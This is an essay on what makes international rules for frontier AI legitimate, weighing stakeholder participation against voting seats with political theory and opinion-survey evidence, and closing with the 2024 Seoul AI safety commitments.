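# Participation or decision seats: what makes international rules on frontier AI legitimate

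## Two sources of legitimacy: being heard and having a vote

Frontier AI usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, called labs, develop these models, and people in many countries use them. Governments, labs, standards bodies and international organisations have therefore begun to write rules for frontier AI that are meant to apply across borders. Some of these rules are legally binding, while others are voluntary, so a lab or government can decline them without breaking the law. In both cases, a few people write rules that many others will have to live with. Political theorists and international lawyers ask what gives the writers the right to do so, which they call the question of legitimacy.

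Defenders of an international code on frontier AI can argue that the people it affects had a chance to object, or that someone with a formal right to decide approved it. A code can easily have one of these defences without the other. Suppose an international body publishes a draft code on how labs should test a model before release. A researcher at a digital-rights charity notices that all the proposed tests are in English. She sends in four pages of comments and perhaps gets ten minutes to speak at a meeting, but she has no vote on whether to adopt the code. A delegate from a government ministry does have a vote, and nothing obliges him to read her comments before he uses it. If the code passes, its defenders can cite her comments for the first defence and his vote for the second.

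The researcher engages in deliberative participation, which means she contributes reasons, objections and information to the discussion of a rule but has no formal right to adopt or block it. The delegate holds a decision seat, a formal position that carries a vote, a veto or a share in the consensus by which a body adopts a rule. The researcher's charity is a civil society organisation, a non-profit group that is independent of government and business and speaks for a cause or a group of people. In many of the papers below, the term NGO (non-governmental organisation) means much the same. Charities, companies, trade unions, universities and individual experts are all non-state actors, meaning participants that are neither governments nor intergovernmental bodies. A body that lets them attend its meetings without a vote, though often with a right to speak, treats them as observers. Neither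 the researcher nor the delegate necessarily has drafting power, the control over a text held by whoever writes its sentences and chooses which comments change them.

### What "legitimate" means

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes normative from sociological legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and encouraging compliance through penalties or benefits. It is legitimate in the sociological sense, also called perceived legitimacy, if people widely believe it has that right. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization usually disagree about whether it has the right to rule, rather than about what other people believe. An institution can have either kind of legitimacy without the other.

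Normative legitimacy requires more than self-interest but less than justice. Buchanan and Keohane tie it to content-independent reasons, which are reasons to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of that particular rule. A member who has agreed to follow a club's rules has such a reason even when one of the rules is silly. An AI lab that follows a testing rule because it would have run the same tests anyway has not yet accepted anybody's authority. A fairly sharp test is whether the lab complies with the first rule it dislikes.

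Good performance does not guarantee perceived legitimacy either. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that even a well-aligned AI system, one that pursues the right objectives and behaves safely, can face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask what right anyone had to choose those objectives. The paper cites social media as evidence. Platforms gave far more people the means to publish and organise, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the terms of online speech.

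Research on the European Union uses another vocabulary, which sorts the sources of legitimacy by stage. Input legitimacy comes from who takes part, and output legitimacy from how well the rule works. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt objected that this leaves out what happens in the "black box" between the two. She argued for a further standard, throughput legitimacy, which comes from how people run the process. Her criteria are efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Votes and comments correspond only loosely to input and throughput. A public consultation counts as input because it widens participation, and it contributes to throughput legitimacy only if the drafters read the replies.

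Those who defend output, meaning a rule's results, as a source of legitimacy have a case in AI, because a testing rule that reliably catches dangerous models does good even if five people wrote it in secret. Higgott, writing on deliberative global governance, holds that effective problem-solving also needs democratic legitimation, for normative reasons. In practice, too, nobody knows how well a rule for a new technology will work when a body adopts it, so an appeal to output rests mostly on expected results.

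### How a treaty, a code and a standard come into being

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Usually, government delegations negotiate a text, a conference or an assembly adopts it, and willing governments sign it. A state then takes on the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, which in most countries requires parliament's approval first. Under the principle of state consent, a treaty binds only the states that have agreed to it, so a state that stops before ratifying has no obligations under it.

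Voting to adopt a treaty does not by itself bind a state. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, mention the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. When they wrote, 85 states had signed it and 4 had ratified it. Parliaments can also block ratification, as the US Senate did in December 2012 with the UN convention on the rights of persons with disabilities.

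There is no fixed procedure for making a non-binding code. Ministers, regulators or company executives agree on a text and publish it under a name other than "treaty", such as "principles", "guidelines", "commitments" or "arrangement". No parliament has to ratify it, and parliaments may hardly notice it. Pauwelyn and colleagues found that the US statute on reporting international agreements to Congress then covered only legally binding ones, and that British governments did not usually publish their memoranda of understanding. Some states prefer non-binding agreements on principle. German federal ministries are instructed to check whether an understanding short of a treaty would be enough before they draft a treaty.

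Such a code can still put pressure on countries. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, issues recommendations that have no legal force. But a country that wants to join must write them into its own law, and the Task Force blacklists countries that do not cooperate, whether or not they are members.

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Experts draft it in committee, circulate it and revise it until they reach consensus, and then a recognised standards body approves and publishes it. Compliance is voluntary, but the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade expects member countries to base their technical rules on international standards where these exist. A standard can therefore limit what laws parliaments can sensibly pass, even if no parliament has read it.

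This gave WTO judges a reason to define "international standard", which they did in a dispute over American labels for dolphin-safe tuna. The panel required a consensus document, approved by a recognised body open to the relevant national body of every WTO member. On appeal, the dolphin-conservation programme behind the rival label failed the openness test because a newcomer could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

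### The case for seats

The delegate's vote rests on well-established principles. State consent protects a country from obligations written by its neighbours, and the equality of states gives a small country the same formal standing as a large one. The delegate also answers to a minister, who answers to a parliament, which answers to voters who can remove it. This chain is long, and the voters have probably never heard of the code on testing AI models, but it traceably connects the delegate to them, whereas the researcher answers to the board of her charity.

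Besson (2022), in *Democratic Representation within International Organizations*, gives this intuition a theoretical basis. She starts from the premise that international law claims authority over peoples as well as governments. Peoples cannot vote on it directly and have to delegate, so its legitimacy depends on who represents whom and whether those represented can keep control. She sets out four principles.

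- Ultimate, effective popular control: peoples must be able to hold on to the power that they delegate, through elections and by other means.
- Political equality: no people may have significantly greater power than others over what the law will be, which for Besson implies that power should be proportional to a people's size.
- Deliberative contestability: peoples or their representatives must be able to contest decisions by argument.
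- Protection of human rights: law-making must respect the rights that make individuals equals and let them exercise control in the first place.

On this account, states are the best representatives available, because they match political communities that already exist and can hold elections. But Besson rejects the idea, which she finds mostly among undemocratic governments, that "one state, one vote" is all that democracy between countries requires. A state is supposed to act as the agent of its people, and if they cannot control it, its seat loses much of its purpose.

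She therefore suggests that an international organisation could accredit only delegates who are politically accountable at home, and ask governments to bring a mandate from their parliaments. It could also weight votes by population or require double majorities, and make states give reasons when they block a decision, as some have proposed for the UN Security Council. States would stay at the centre, but cities, regions and private groups could join as additional representatives of the same peoples, to make up for what states do badly.

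Besson also objects that international organisations talk of "governance" and "stakeholders" where a state would have to talk of government and citizens. She thinks these softer words have helped to take politics out of decisions that are political. She asks why health should be a political matter within a state but a job for experts internationally. One could ask the same about the level of risk at which a lab must hold back a model.

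Besson confines her argument to intergovernmental organisations with their own legal personality. She excludes loose networks, conferences and private bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), although she grants that they also raise questions of legitimacy. This limit matters a good deal for AI because her theory was not designed to assess summit pledges or technical standards.

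### The case for participation

Defenders of the researcher start from the idea that legitimacy depends on reasons. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, most fully in *Between Facts and Norms*, holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. He developed the idea for morality and the law of democratic states, and international lawyers have since tried applying it to international law. *Discourse Theory and International Law* (von Bogdandy and Habermas, 2013) discusses the idea, following a four-day meeting on *Between Facts and Norms* and international order.

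Habermas requires that there be reasons which the people affected could accept. He does not require that they all actually agree, which would give the stubborn a veto. Nor does a vote alone make the result valid on his account, since a majority can outvote people without having an answer to their objections. The only practical way to find out whether acceptable reasons exist is to let those affected object and see whether anyone can answer them. For the draft code, this means that somebody has to explain why English-only tests are good enough, or change the tests.

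Steffek (2003), in *The legitimation of international governance*, examines perceived rather than normative legitimacy, asking how international organisations often gain acceptance as legitimate without democratic participation or control. Steffek looks for the answer in discourse, specifically in how the organisations justify what they do. According to *The Elusive Basis of Legitimacy in Global Governance* (2004), part of the explanation is that many international organisations have narrow mandates, so people see them as something like a bureaucracy with one job. That acceptance is harder to maintain once their decisions affect other policy areas. General-purpose AI looks like a hard case for any such body, since a rule about one model can affect medicine, policing and schoolwork at the same time.

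The stakeholder claim is different, although people often confuse the two. It holds that the groups a rule affects should have their own representatives in the process, whatever state they live in. Terry Macdonald's *Global Stakeholder Democracy* (2008) is one of the few works that Besson credits with joining a theory of international democracy to a theory of representation. If a rule affects the workers who label training data for labs, a follower of Habermas can be content if someone, not necessarily a data worker, raises their objections and the drafters answer them properly. A stakeholder theorist wants the workers to have their own representative in the process. Taken further, the stakeholder claim becomes a demand for a vote, which is a claim that the wrong people hold the seats rather than a claim about participation.

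### Thin consent and thick consensus

Pauwelyn and colleagues, three international lawyers, make the boldest case for participation. Drawing on a two-year project with over 40 scholars and 30 case studies, they argue that governments are turning away from treaties and that what replaces them may be more legitimate. They support the first claim with counts that compare the 1990s with the 2000s.

| What Pauwelyn and colleagues counted | 1990s | 2000s |
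|---|---|---|
| New multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General | 37 | 20 |
| Multilateral entries in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 |
| Bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 12,566 | 9,484 |
| Treaties sent to the US Senate | 210 | 136 |

Every decade since the 1950s had produced at least 34 new multilateral treaties. There were only nine between 2005 and 2010, and Pauwelyn and colleagues found none for 2011, 2012 and 2013. Over roughly the same period, the number of ISO standards grew from under 10,000 in 2000 to more than 19,000.

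The fall is real, but the figures need careful interpretation. The zero for 2013 seems inconsistent with the Arms Trade Treaty, adopted that year, which the same article mentions as a recent breakthrough. The Dutch treaty database shows a much smaller decline in multilateral entries, from 619 to 587, and the series ends in 2013. Pauwelyn and colleagues attribute the decline partly to treaties already covering most major issues, and partly to the financial crisis and a backlash against the treaty-making of the 1990s. The fall shows that governments were making fewer treaties, but it doesn't show that treaties had become less legitimate.

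The second half of the argument, which does not depend on the counts, is that state consent is both too lenient and too strict a test. Pauwelyn and colleagues call the basis of traditional international law "thin state consent". It is too lenient because it requires only that states agreed, regardless of who took part, whether the process was open or whether the result makes sense. If two unelected heads of state talk in secret for five minutes and record their agreement in minutes they both accept, they have made a treaty that binds their countries as firmly as one that followed five years of public dialogue and two parliamentary votes. Consent is too strict because a deal on climate or trade needs the agreement of every state involved, so the smallest minority interest can hold it up.

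They contrast this with "thick stakeholder consensus", which they see emerging among standards bodies and informal networks. It involves checks on the source and authority of the body that makes the rule, the openness and neutrality of its procedure, and the quality and general acceptance of the result. The last check is based on the definition of consensus in ISO/IEC Guide 2, a standards vocabulary shared by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide defines consensus as general agreement, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from "any important part of the concerned interests". The process must also seek to take everyone's views into account and to reconcile conflicting arguments.

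This kind of consensus demands more than a treaty does in one respect, because a committee that ignored an objection has not reached consensus even if most of its members are happy. It demands less in another, because no single participant has an automatic veto. To block consensus, an objector has to be important, object to something of substance and keep objecting. Pauwelyn and colleagues think this gives people a reason to compromise, because they know the others can eventually go ahead without them. They also note that, oddly, the tuna ruling requires an outside standard to pass tests of openness and consensus before it has any effect in WTO law, while a treaty needs only consent. They add that the WTO itself would fail the openness test its judges apply to standards bodies, because existing members can keep an applicant out.

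It is harder to say how much of this consensus exists in practice. One of the article's main examples is the Internet Governance Forum, an open annual meeting on internet policy. At its 2010 meeting in Vilnius, 21 per cent of participants came from civil society, 23 per cent from business, 24 per cent from governments and 22 per cent from technical and academic communities. This balance is impressive, but the Forum makes no binding decisions, which makes equal representation easier to achieve. Participation figures also cannot show that the Forum shapes decisions made elsewhere.

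In the decision-making bodies that Pauwelyn and colleagues studied, the core problem was the treatment of outsiders. The International Conference on Harmonisation, which sets requirements for registering medicines, brought together regulators and drug companies from the United States, the European Union and Japan, though the companies lost their veto in 2012. It excluded patients' and consumers' organisations, and Brazil and China came under pressure to adopt standards they had not helped write. The Conference's guidance on clinical trials let companies give a control group placebos instead of a proven treatment. Companies often ran such trials in developing countries, where costs were lower, and patients died whom the proven treatment could have saved. Pauwelyn and colleagues suggest this might not have happened if developing countries had helped write the guidance. They report milder versions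 of the same problem elsewhere. For example, the scheme against conflict diamonds included the industry and NGOs, but nobody represented the small miners who dig by hand.

### Who elected them?

The standard complaint against participation is that nobody elected the NGOs. Besson points out that most NGOs face no election or other control by the people they claim to speak for. They are concentrated in some regions and around some interests, their budgets differ enormously, and outsiders often cannot see how they reach decisions. In a later work, *Democratic Representation in, through, and by International Organizations*, Besson adds that talk of including stakeholders can disguise private capture, with companies and rich foundations entering as self-appointed representatives.

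The complaint is strong against an NGO that wants a vote, but much weaker against the researcher with her four pages. She can be right about the English-only tests without representing anyone, and a delegate who replied "who elected you?" would not have answered her. Money still affects who gets heard, though. A lab can put ten lawyers on a consultation while a charity can spare one person for an afternoon, and drafters can only respond to the objections that reach them.

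Abiri discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like panel set up by the company to review its decisions on what users may post. Such a board can make the use of power less arbitrary, but in Abiri's view it cannot justify the company having that power at all. He extends the point to labs that write "constitutions" and safety rules for models used worldwide. A lab could consult widely and reply to every comment, yet still lack authorisation from anyone.

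Many governments also lack a mandate from the people they speak for. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that state consent is enough to make an international institution legitimate, because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. If a government has no right to speak for its people, it cannot pass that right to anyone else by signing a treaty. They do not think counting only democracies' consent would be enough, and they consider full global democracy an unrealistic standard. Besson adds that even elected governments face little scrutiny at home for what they do abroad, and Pauwelyn and colleagues describe parliamentary approval of treaties as often a rubber stamp on a finished deal. This seems to be the same objection that participation faces, but it does more damage to decision seats, because a delegate's vote, unlike a researcher's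 comment, can settle what others must do.

The other weakness of seats is the veto. Where every state must consent, any one of them can block a rule without giving a reason. Besson counts this use of consent among the democratic failings of states and would replace it with a broader principle of state participation that relies less on the veto. But a veto can also protect states from rules they don't want, and Brazil and China had no such means of refusing the drug standards. Power also still matters without a veto. Under the ISO/IEC definition of consensus, somebody has to judge whether an objection is sustained and whether the objector is an important part of the interests concerned. Besson warns that consensus among states tends to favour powerful ones, which can draw on their existing coalitions.

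### Five questions to ask of any process

Surveys and experiments can help answer the empirical question of whether the public trusts a rule more when NGOs or citizens have had a say in it. The normative dispute is easier to handle as separate questions, because the same process can do well on one and badly on another. Five questions cover most of what the two sides disagree about.

1. Who may speak? This includes who hears about the draft in time and who can afford to reply.
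2. Who writes the text? A process can invite a thousand comments and leave the choice among them to three people.
3. Who adopts the rule, and who can block it? Here it matters whether the body needs every member's consent, a majority, or a consensus that a chair declares, and whether those who hold the seats answer to anyone at home.
4. Who must answer objections with reasons? On the deliberative view a process without such a duty has collected opinions and no more.
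5. Whom does the rule bind? The honest answer takes in those who face pressure to comply as well as those with a legal duty. Brazil and China belong under this question in the case of the drug standards, and under none of the other four.

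## What surveys and experiments find about voice, votes and perceived legitimacy

Researchers commonly measure perceived legitimacy by asking people how much confidence they have in an organisation, rather than whether it has the right to make rules. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) defend this choice in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, arguing that confidence goes beyond short-term satisfaction with what an organisation delivers. "Confidence" also differs in meaning from "democracy", "effectiveness" and "fairness", so researchers can test which of these qualities produces it. The measure is sensible but imperfect, because people can have confidence in an organisation without thinking it has the right to make rules.

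The studies also differ in method. Some researchers ask people for their views and look for patterns in the answers. Others run survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen respondents an extra piece of information and compare their answers with those of a control group. Because the groups are random, a large enough difference between their answers can be attributed to the information. But the information is usually a single sentence in a questionnaire, which is rarely how people form their opinion of the United Nations.

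### Elites and their own country's say

Governments that want more votes in an international body often argue that it will otherwise lose legitimacy. Germany, for example, has long asked for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, saying that the Council should reflect how the world has changed since 1945. Tallberg and Verhaegen (2020), in *The Legitimacy of International Institutions among Rising and Established Powers*, tested whether influential people judge institutions by their own country's say in them. Their data come from interviews with 722 people in six countries between October 2017 and August 2019. About half were politicians, party officials, civil servants and diplomats, and the rest held senior positions in the media, civil society, research and business. The interviewees rated their confidence in eight institutions on a four-point scale.

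Tallberg and Verhaegen first compared elites' confidence in international institutions with their countries' formal representation. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) allocates votes largely by economic weight, so one might expect American elites to have more confidence in it than South African elites do. One might also expect American and Russian elites to have the most confidence in the Security Council, where their countries hold permanent seats with a veto. The table gives the share of elites who had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence.

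| Country | Share of IMF votes | Confidence in the IMF | Permanent Security Council seat | Confidence in the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.52% | 63% | Yes | 55% |
| Germany | 5.32% | 56% | No | 55% |
| Russia | 2.59% | 45% | Yes | 73% |
| Brazil | 2.22% | 63% | No | 59% |
| South Africa | 0.64% | 37% | No | 33% |
| Philippines | 0.44% | 44% | No | 52% |

Elites' confidence in the IMF roughly followed their country's voting power, although Brazilian elites were as confident as American ones and Brazil has about a seventh of the United States' votes. Confidence in the Security Council hardly followed formal power, since American elites were no more confident than German ones even though the United States has a permanent seat and Germany does not. The link was even weaker for the G20. The Philippines is not a member, yet 43 per cent of its elites had confidence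 in the group, compared with 39 per cent in Germany and 30 per cent in South Africa, both members.

Tallberg and Verhaegen found the best fit between membership and elite confidence at the International Criminal Court. Germany and Brazil are members, and 98 per cent of German elites and 81 per cent of Brazilian elites had confidence in the court. Confidence was lower in Russia and the United States, which are not members. But as Tallberg and Verhaegen point out, a country whose elites distrust a court is less likely to join it, so distrust may explain why some countries are not members. South Africa was formally still a member, yet only 31 per cent of its elites had confidence in the court. South African elites also rated six of the eight institutions lower than elites in any of the other five countries did, which looks more like general scepticism than a response to any particular voting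 rule.

Country averages can hide differences between individuals, so Tallberg and Verhaegen also asked respondents how much influence they thought their country had in the IMF, the Security Council and the UN's climate convention. They then checked whether people who saw more influence had more confidence in the institution, holding constant their satisfaction with how democratic, effective and fair it was. The odds ratios were 1.25 for the IMF, 1.23 for the climate convention and 1.48 for the Security Council, where 1 would mean no link. None of these was statistically significant, nor was any of the 18 estimates for single countries. In all three institutions, people who were more satisfied with the institution's fairness and effectiveness tended to have more confidence in it. Tallberg and Verhaegen conclude that a reform will gain legitimacy only if people think it makes an institution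 more democratic, effective or fair.

A country's influence may still make a difference. All three odds ratios are above 1, and on a rough calculation from its standard error, the true figure for the Security Council could be anything from slightly below 1 to well above 2. Holding fairness constant can also hide the effect of influence. If a diplomat thinks the IMF is unfair because her country has so few votes in it, comparing her only with people who find it equally unfair removes the effect we are looking for. Tallberg and Verhaegen can partly answer this objection, because perceived influence was only weakly correlated with satisfaction in their data. They also advise caution about generalising, because they selected their respondents rather than drawing a random sample, and the survey did not cover China, India, Japan or Britain.

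### Publics and the votes of developing countries

An IMF reform that took effect in 2016 raised developing countries' share of the votes on its Executive Board by six percentage points. European countries also gave up two of the board's 24 seats to developing countries. In *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues used this reform to study public opinion. Descriptive representation means that decision-makers share relevant characteristics with the people they represent, in this case coming from developing countries.

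In 2019, researchers ran the same experiment in Argentina, China and Turkey. A control group read one neutral sentence about what the IMF does. Another group also read that recent reforms had shifted power from rich countries towards developing ones, and a further group read that rich countries hold significantly more power than developing ones. Both statements were true. The survey then asked respondents in Argentina whether their country should continue its IMF programme, those in Turkey whether theirs should seek the IMF's help, and those in China whether theirs should support the IMF's role in the world economy.

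People who had read about the reform were more favourable than people who had read about the power of rich countries. With controls for age, politics and other characteristics, the difference was 0.16 points in Argentina and 0.17 in Turkey, on five-point scales, and 0.36 in China, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each difference is about 4 per cent of the scale's length. The Argentine result is the weakest, as it drops to 0.10 and loses significance without the controls. Compared with the control group, reading about the reform raised support in China and Turkey but had no detectable effect in Argentina. Reading about rich countries' dominance had no significant effect in any of the three, perhaps because people already assumed it.

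McDowell and colleagues ran a follow-up in China in October 2020 to test whether any good news about a reform would raise support. One group read that the IMF had harmonised administrative processes across its departments. This news had no effect, while the news about developing countries again raised support, by 0.18 points.

To find out why the news affected support for the IMF, McDowell and colleagues also asked respondents whether they trusted it to make decisions fairly and whether they expected borrowers to get favourable terms. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. Perceived fairness accounted for 0.09 of the 0.16 points in Argentina, 0.10 of the 0.16 in Turkey and the whole effect in China. In Argentina and Turkey, however, the difference between fairness and self-interest was smaller than their summary suggests.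 The estimates for favourable terms were only slightly lower, at 0.07 and 0.08, although neither was significant. A further analysis that separated the two beliefs favoured fairness in all three countries. But the researchers could randomise only the news, not the beliefs, so any such analysis has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both a person's belief about fairness and her support for the IMF.

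### How both results can be right

The elite survey and the experiments measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Tallberg and Verhaegen asked elites about the influence of their own state, and the results suggest that it hardly matters. McDowell and colleagues described a gain in votes for developing countries as a group, and their results suggest that the distribution of votes does matter. Argentina's own share of IMF votes fell slightly under the reform, so Argentines who warmed to the IMF were not responding to a gain for their own country, unless they wrongly assumed that Argentina was among the winners. The sentence they read did not rule that out.

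The respondents were also very different. An official in a finance ministry already knows how the IMF votes, so a sentence about it is unlikely to change her mind. Members of the public often do not know. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2025) recall in *Public opinion and international organizations* that scholars long assumed the public knew and cared little about foreign affairs unless it felt directly threatened. In independent research, *The Elite-Citizen Gap in International Organisation Legitimacy* (Dellmuth, Scholte and colleagues, 2022) found persistent differences in how elites and the general public see international organisations.

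Finally, an experiment can detect effects that a survey of elites would probably miss. Tallberg and Verhaegen had around 650 usable answers for each institution, from people in six countries who differed in many other ways. A shift of 4 per cent along a scale could easily go undetected in such data.

Tallberg and Verhaegen expect a reform to gain legitimacy when people see it as fair. This fits McDowell and colleagues' results rather well, since many of their respondents seem to have seen the IMF's reform as fair. Dellmuth and colleagues report a similar finding by Johnson (2011), that organisations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. An international body for AI would probably gain more acceptance by distributing votes in a way that outsiders find fair than by giving a seat to whichever government complains most.

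### What the public thinks of participation

The votes discussed so far all belonged to governments. Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) studied whether involving civil society makes the public see global environmental governance as more legitimate. According to Dellmuth and colleagues, they found that it does, because citizens tend to favour such involvement and reward procedures that provide for it. People who never read the four pages by the researcher from the digital-rights charity may therefore still trust the code more because she was invited to write them.

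Dellmuth and colleagues tested a wider range of qualities in their own experiment. In autumn 2016 the polling company YouGov surveyed about 5,700 people online in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Respondents rated their confidence in an organisation from 0 to 10, and all but the control group first read a one-sentence claim about it. They did this in three rounds, on the UN's work on military conflict, its work on climate change, and the IMF. On average across the three rounds, each of the six claims raised confidence significantly.

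| What respondents read about the organisation | Quality tested | Rise in confidence (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | Democratic performance | 0.528 |
| It responds on time | Technocratic procedure | 0.460 |
| It holds its meetings in public | Democratic procedure | 0.425 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | Fair performance | 0.383 |
| Its actions are effective | Technocratic performance | 0.368 |
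| All countries have an equal say in its decisions | Fair procedure | 0.256 |

The largest effect is roughly as large as the gap between average confidence in the Security Council and in the IMF. Dellmuth and colleagues conclude that people care about both procedure and performance, and that legitimacy should not be reduced to either.

Each figure in the table compares a group with the control group, not with the other groups, so the table doesn't establish that open meetings raise confidence more than equal votes do. Dellmuth and colleagues place both participation and transparency under democratic procedure, but their claim about public meetings tests only transparency, because a public meeting can let people listen without letting them speak. The claims were also hypothetical. The IMF does not give all countries an equal say, and respondents who knew this had good reason to ignore the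 claim that it does. That may be why this was the only one of the six claims that had no significant effect on confidence in the IMF.

The results also depended heavily on the organisation. For the Security Council, only the two claims about democracy had significant effects, and for climate change no claim did. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023), in *Communication about Procedure and Performance*, added a round on regional organisations such as the European Union and the African Union. They found no significant effects, although each regional sample came from a single country. Including this round lowered the average effects to between 0.241 and 0.419.

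Dellmuth and Tallberg offer several possible explanations for these differences. People may regard action on climate change as good in itself, and so care less about how the UN organises it, while the IMF's aims are easier to dispute. They may also expect more of organisations with more authority. None of the studies in this section covered AI, and it is hard to guess which of these bodies an AI rule-maker would resemble. If people saw it mainly as protection against a common danger, its procedures might matter as little to them as those of the climate convention. If it told companies and governments what they may build, people might hold it to the standards they apply to the IMF.

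### What the participants think

Agné, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2015), in *Does stakeholder involvement foster democratic legitimacy in international organizations?*, ran a large survey of stakeholder organisations, such as civil society groups, some of which were much more involved in international organisations than others. The more involved groups did not view these bodies more favourably than the less involved groups did. Agné and colleagues conclude that involvement does not improve stakeholders' perceptions of democratic legitimacy.

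Hanegraaff and Poletti (2017), in *The stakeholder model paradox*, start from the same puzzle. Organisations give non-state actors access partly to become more legitimate, but non-state actors do not regard the more open organisations as more legitimate. Hanegraaff and Poletti look for part of the answer in how global politics encourages advocacy at home.

A simpler explanation may be that participants know more than the public does. A newspaper reader learns that charities helped shape a code on testing AI models, while a researcher who took part knows whether anyone replied to her point about English-only tests. The groups with the most serious complaints may also work hardest to take part, which would make involvement look less effective than it is. It is hard to separate these explanations with a survey that compares existing groups.

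If the public approves of participation but the participants are unimpressed, defenders of participation have a problem. An organisation could win public confidence by inviting NGOs and ignoring what they say, without anyone but the NGOs noticing.

### Does participation get in the way of decisions?

Since people also care about results, participation could reduce an organisation's legitimacy if it made decisions harder to reach. Vikberg's conference paper *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations* examines this risk with data on 15 decision-making bodies in eight global organisations between 1975 and 2017. He counted the resolutions, decisions and other policies that each body adopted, and the non-state organisations that attended its meetings. Because an organisation may adopt more policies in a given year simply because the world has more problems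 that year, his strictest analysis compares two bodies of the same organisation in the same year.

Vikberg found no general link between participation and the number of policies, but the relationship depended on what participants could do. Where they could take an active part, for example by making statements, ten more participants were associated with about 4 per cent more policies, while ten more who could only watch were associated with about 2 per cent fewer. Whether participants came from civil society or business made no clear difference.

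More participants were also associated with more policies, up to about 365 participants, and with fewer policies beyond that. Most bodies were far below this point, typically with 20 to 40 participants. Only the ministerial conference of the World Trade Organization passed it, in four of the years studied.

These findings are fragile because they depend a good deal on one organisation, the WTO. When Vikberg left out the WTO conference, the advantage of active participation reversed in his strictest analysis. He considers that version unreliable because it loses much of the data on bodies with passive participation, which is a fair point.

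The number of policies adopted is also a strange measure of success, as Vikberg partly acknowledges when he notes that a policy can be watered down or ignored. His example of participation hindering agreement is the 2003 WTO meeting in Cancún, where campaigners helped poorer countries resist the trade liberalisation that richer countries wanted. A meeting that ends without agreement counts as a failure in his data, but those campaigners were presumably pleased with the outcome.

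### Nobody here tests voice against votes

None of these studies varies both participation and decision seats in one design. Tallberg and Verhaegen studied the influence of states, as did McDowell and colleagues, while Agné and colleagues studied the involvement of stakeholders. The experiment by Dellmuth and colleagues comes closest, because it includes claims about open meetings and about an equal say. But no respondent read both claims about the same organisation, and the equal say was for countries rather than civil society.

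Vikberg's results don't show whether giving non-state actors a vote achieves anything that letting them speak does not. The scale of access he used runs from no rights to rights like those of a member state, including a vote. But he reduced it to no access, passive access and active access, so voting rights have no category of their own.

To test directly whether a vote adds to perceived legitimacy once drafters have to respond to objections, researchers would need at least four versions of the same story. In each, an international body adopts a code on testing AI models, and civil society groups have a right to comment and get a reply, a vote, both, or neither. Researchers would have to survey NGO staff and government delegates as well as the public, because participants seem to see these arrangements so differently. They should also ask whether a lab ought to follow a rule in the code that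 it disagrees with, which is much closer to legitimacy than a question about confidence.

### Why belief does not establish a right to rule

Even if this experiment had found that votes for civil society raised confidence by a full point, it wouldn't follow that a body with such votes has the right to make rules for AI labs. People can be wrong about an institution, and confidence based on a false claim doesn't give it a right to rule. The experiments also show how little it takes to change people's minds. Of the three bodies in the 2019 study, only the climate convention gives states an equal formal say, but the claim of equality raised average confidence across all three.

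In the concluding chapter of their book, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) report that citizens also adjust their opinions of an international organisation when elites publicly praise or criticise it. A minister who praises an organisation in a speech can therefore raise its perceived legitimacy without changing its voting rules or giving anyone new power to hold its delegates to account.

Whose beliefs researchers measure also matters, because national averages reveal little about the people a rule burdens most. Workers who label training data are a tiny part of any national sample, and they could all reject a code that most of the public trusts.

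Tallberg and Verhaegen find no link between a state's influence and its elites' confidence, so they suspect that governments which complain about their lack of voice are mostly bargaining for concessions. They may be right about the motive, but a government can make a sound argument for selfish reasons, and they come close to treating elites' confidence as evidence of whether the complaints are justified. Whether South Africa should have more than 0.64 per cent of the IMF's votes depends on what a fair distribution would be, which a survey of about 120 South African professionals' confidence in the IMF cannot establish.

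Surveys can still count against a normative theory if the theory makes a prediction. Some supporters of stakeholder participation claim that it will lead stakeholders to see international organisations as more democratic. Agné and colleagues tested this claim and found that stakeholders disagree, so its supporters have to explain why. Survey results can't refute someone who defends participation on the grounds that drafters owe people an answer to their objections, because that argument makes no such prediction.

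## Safety commitments agreed between governments and AI companies at the summits

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks within limits they would set themselves. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first genuinely global agreement to involve advanced AI companies from so many regions. Each developer signed for itself, without a vote, so the rule binds only the companies that adopted it.

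### What the companies promised

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertakes to assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it will stay below them. It decides in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. It may then continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that its safeguards would bring the remaining risk back below the threshold. If no safeguards can do that, it must not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies agreed to publish all this in a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

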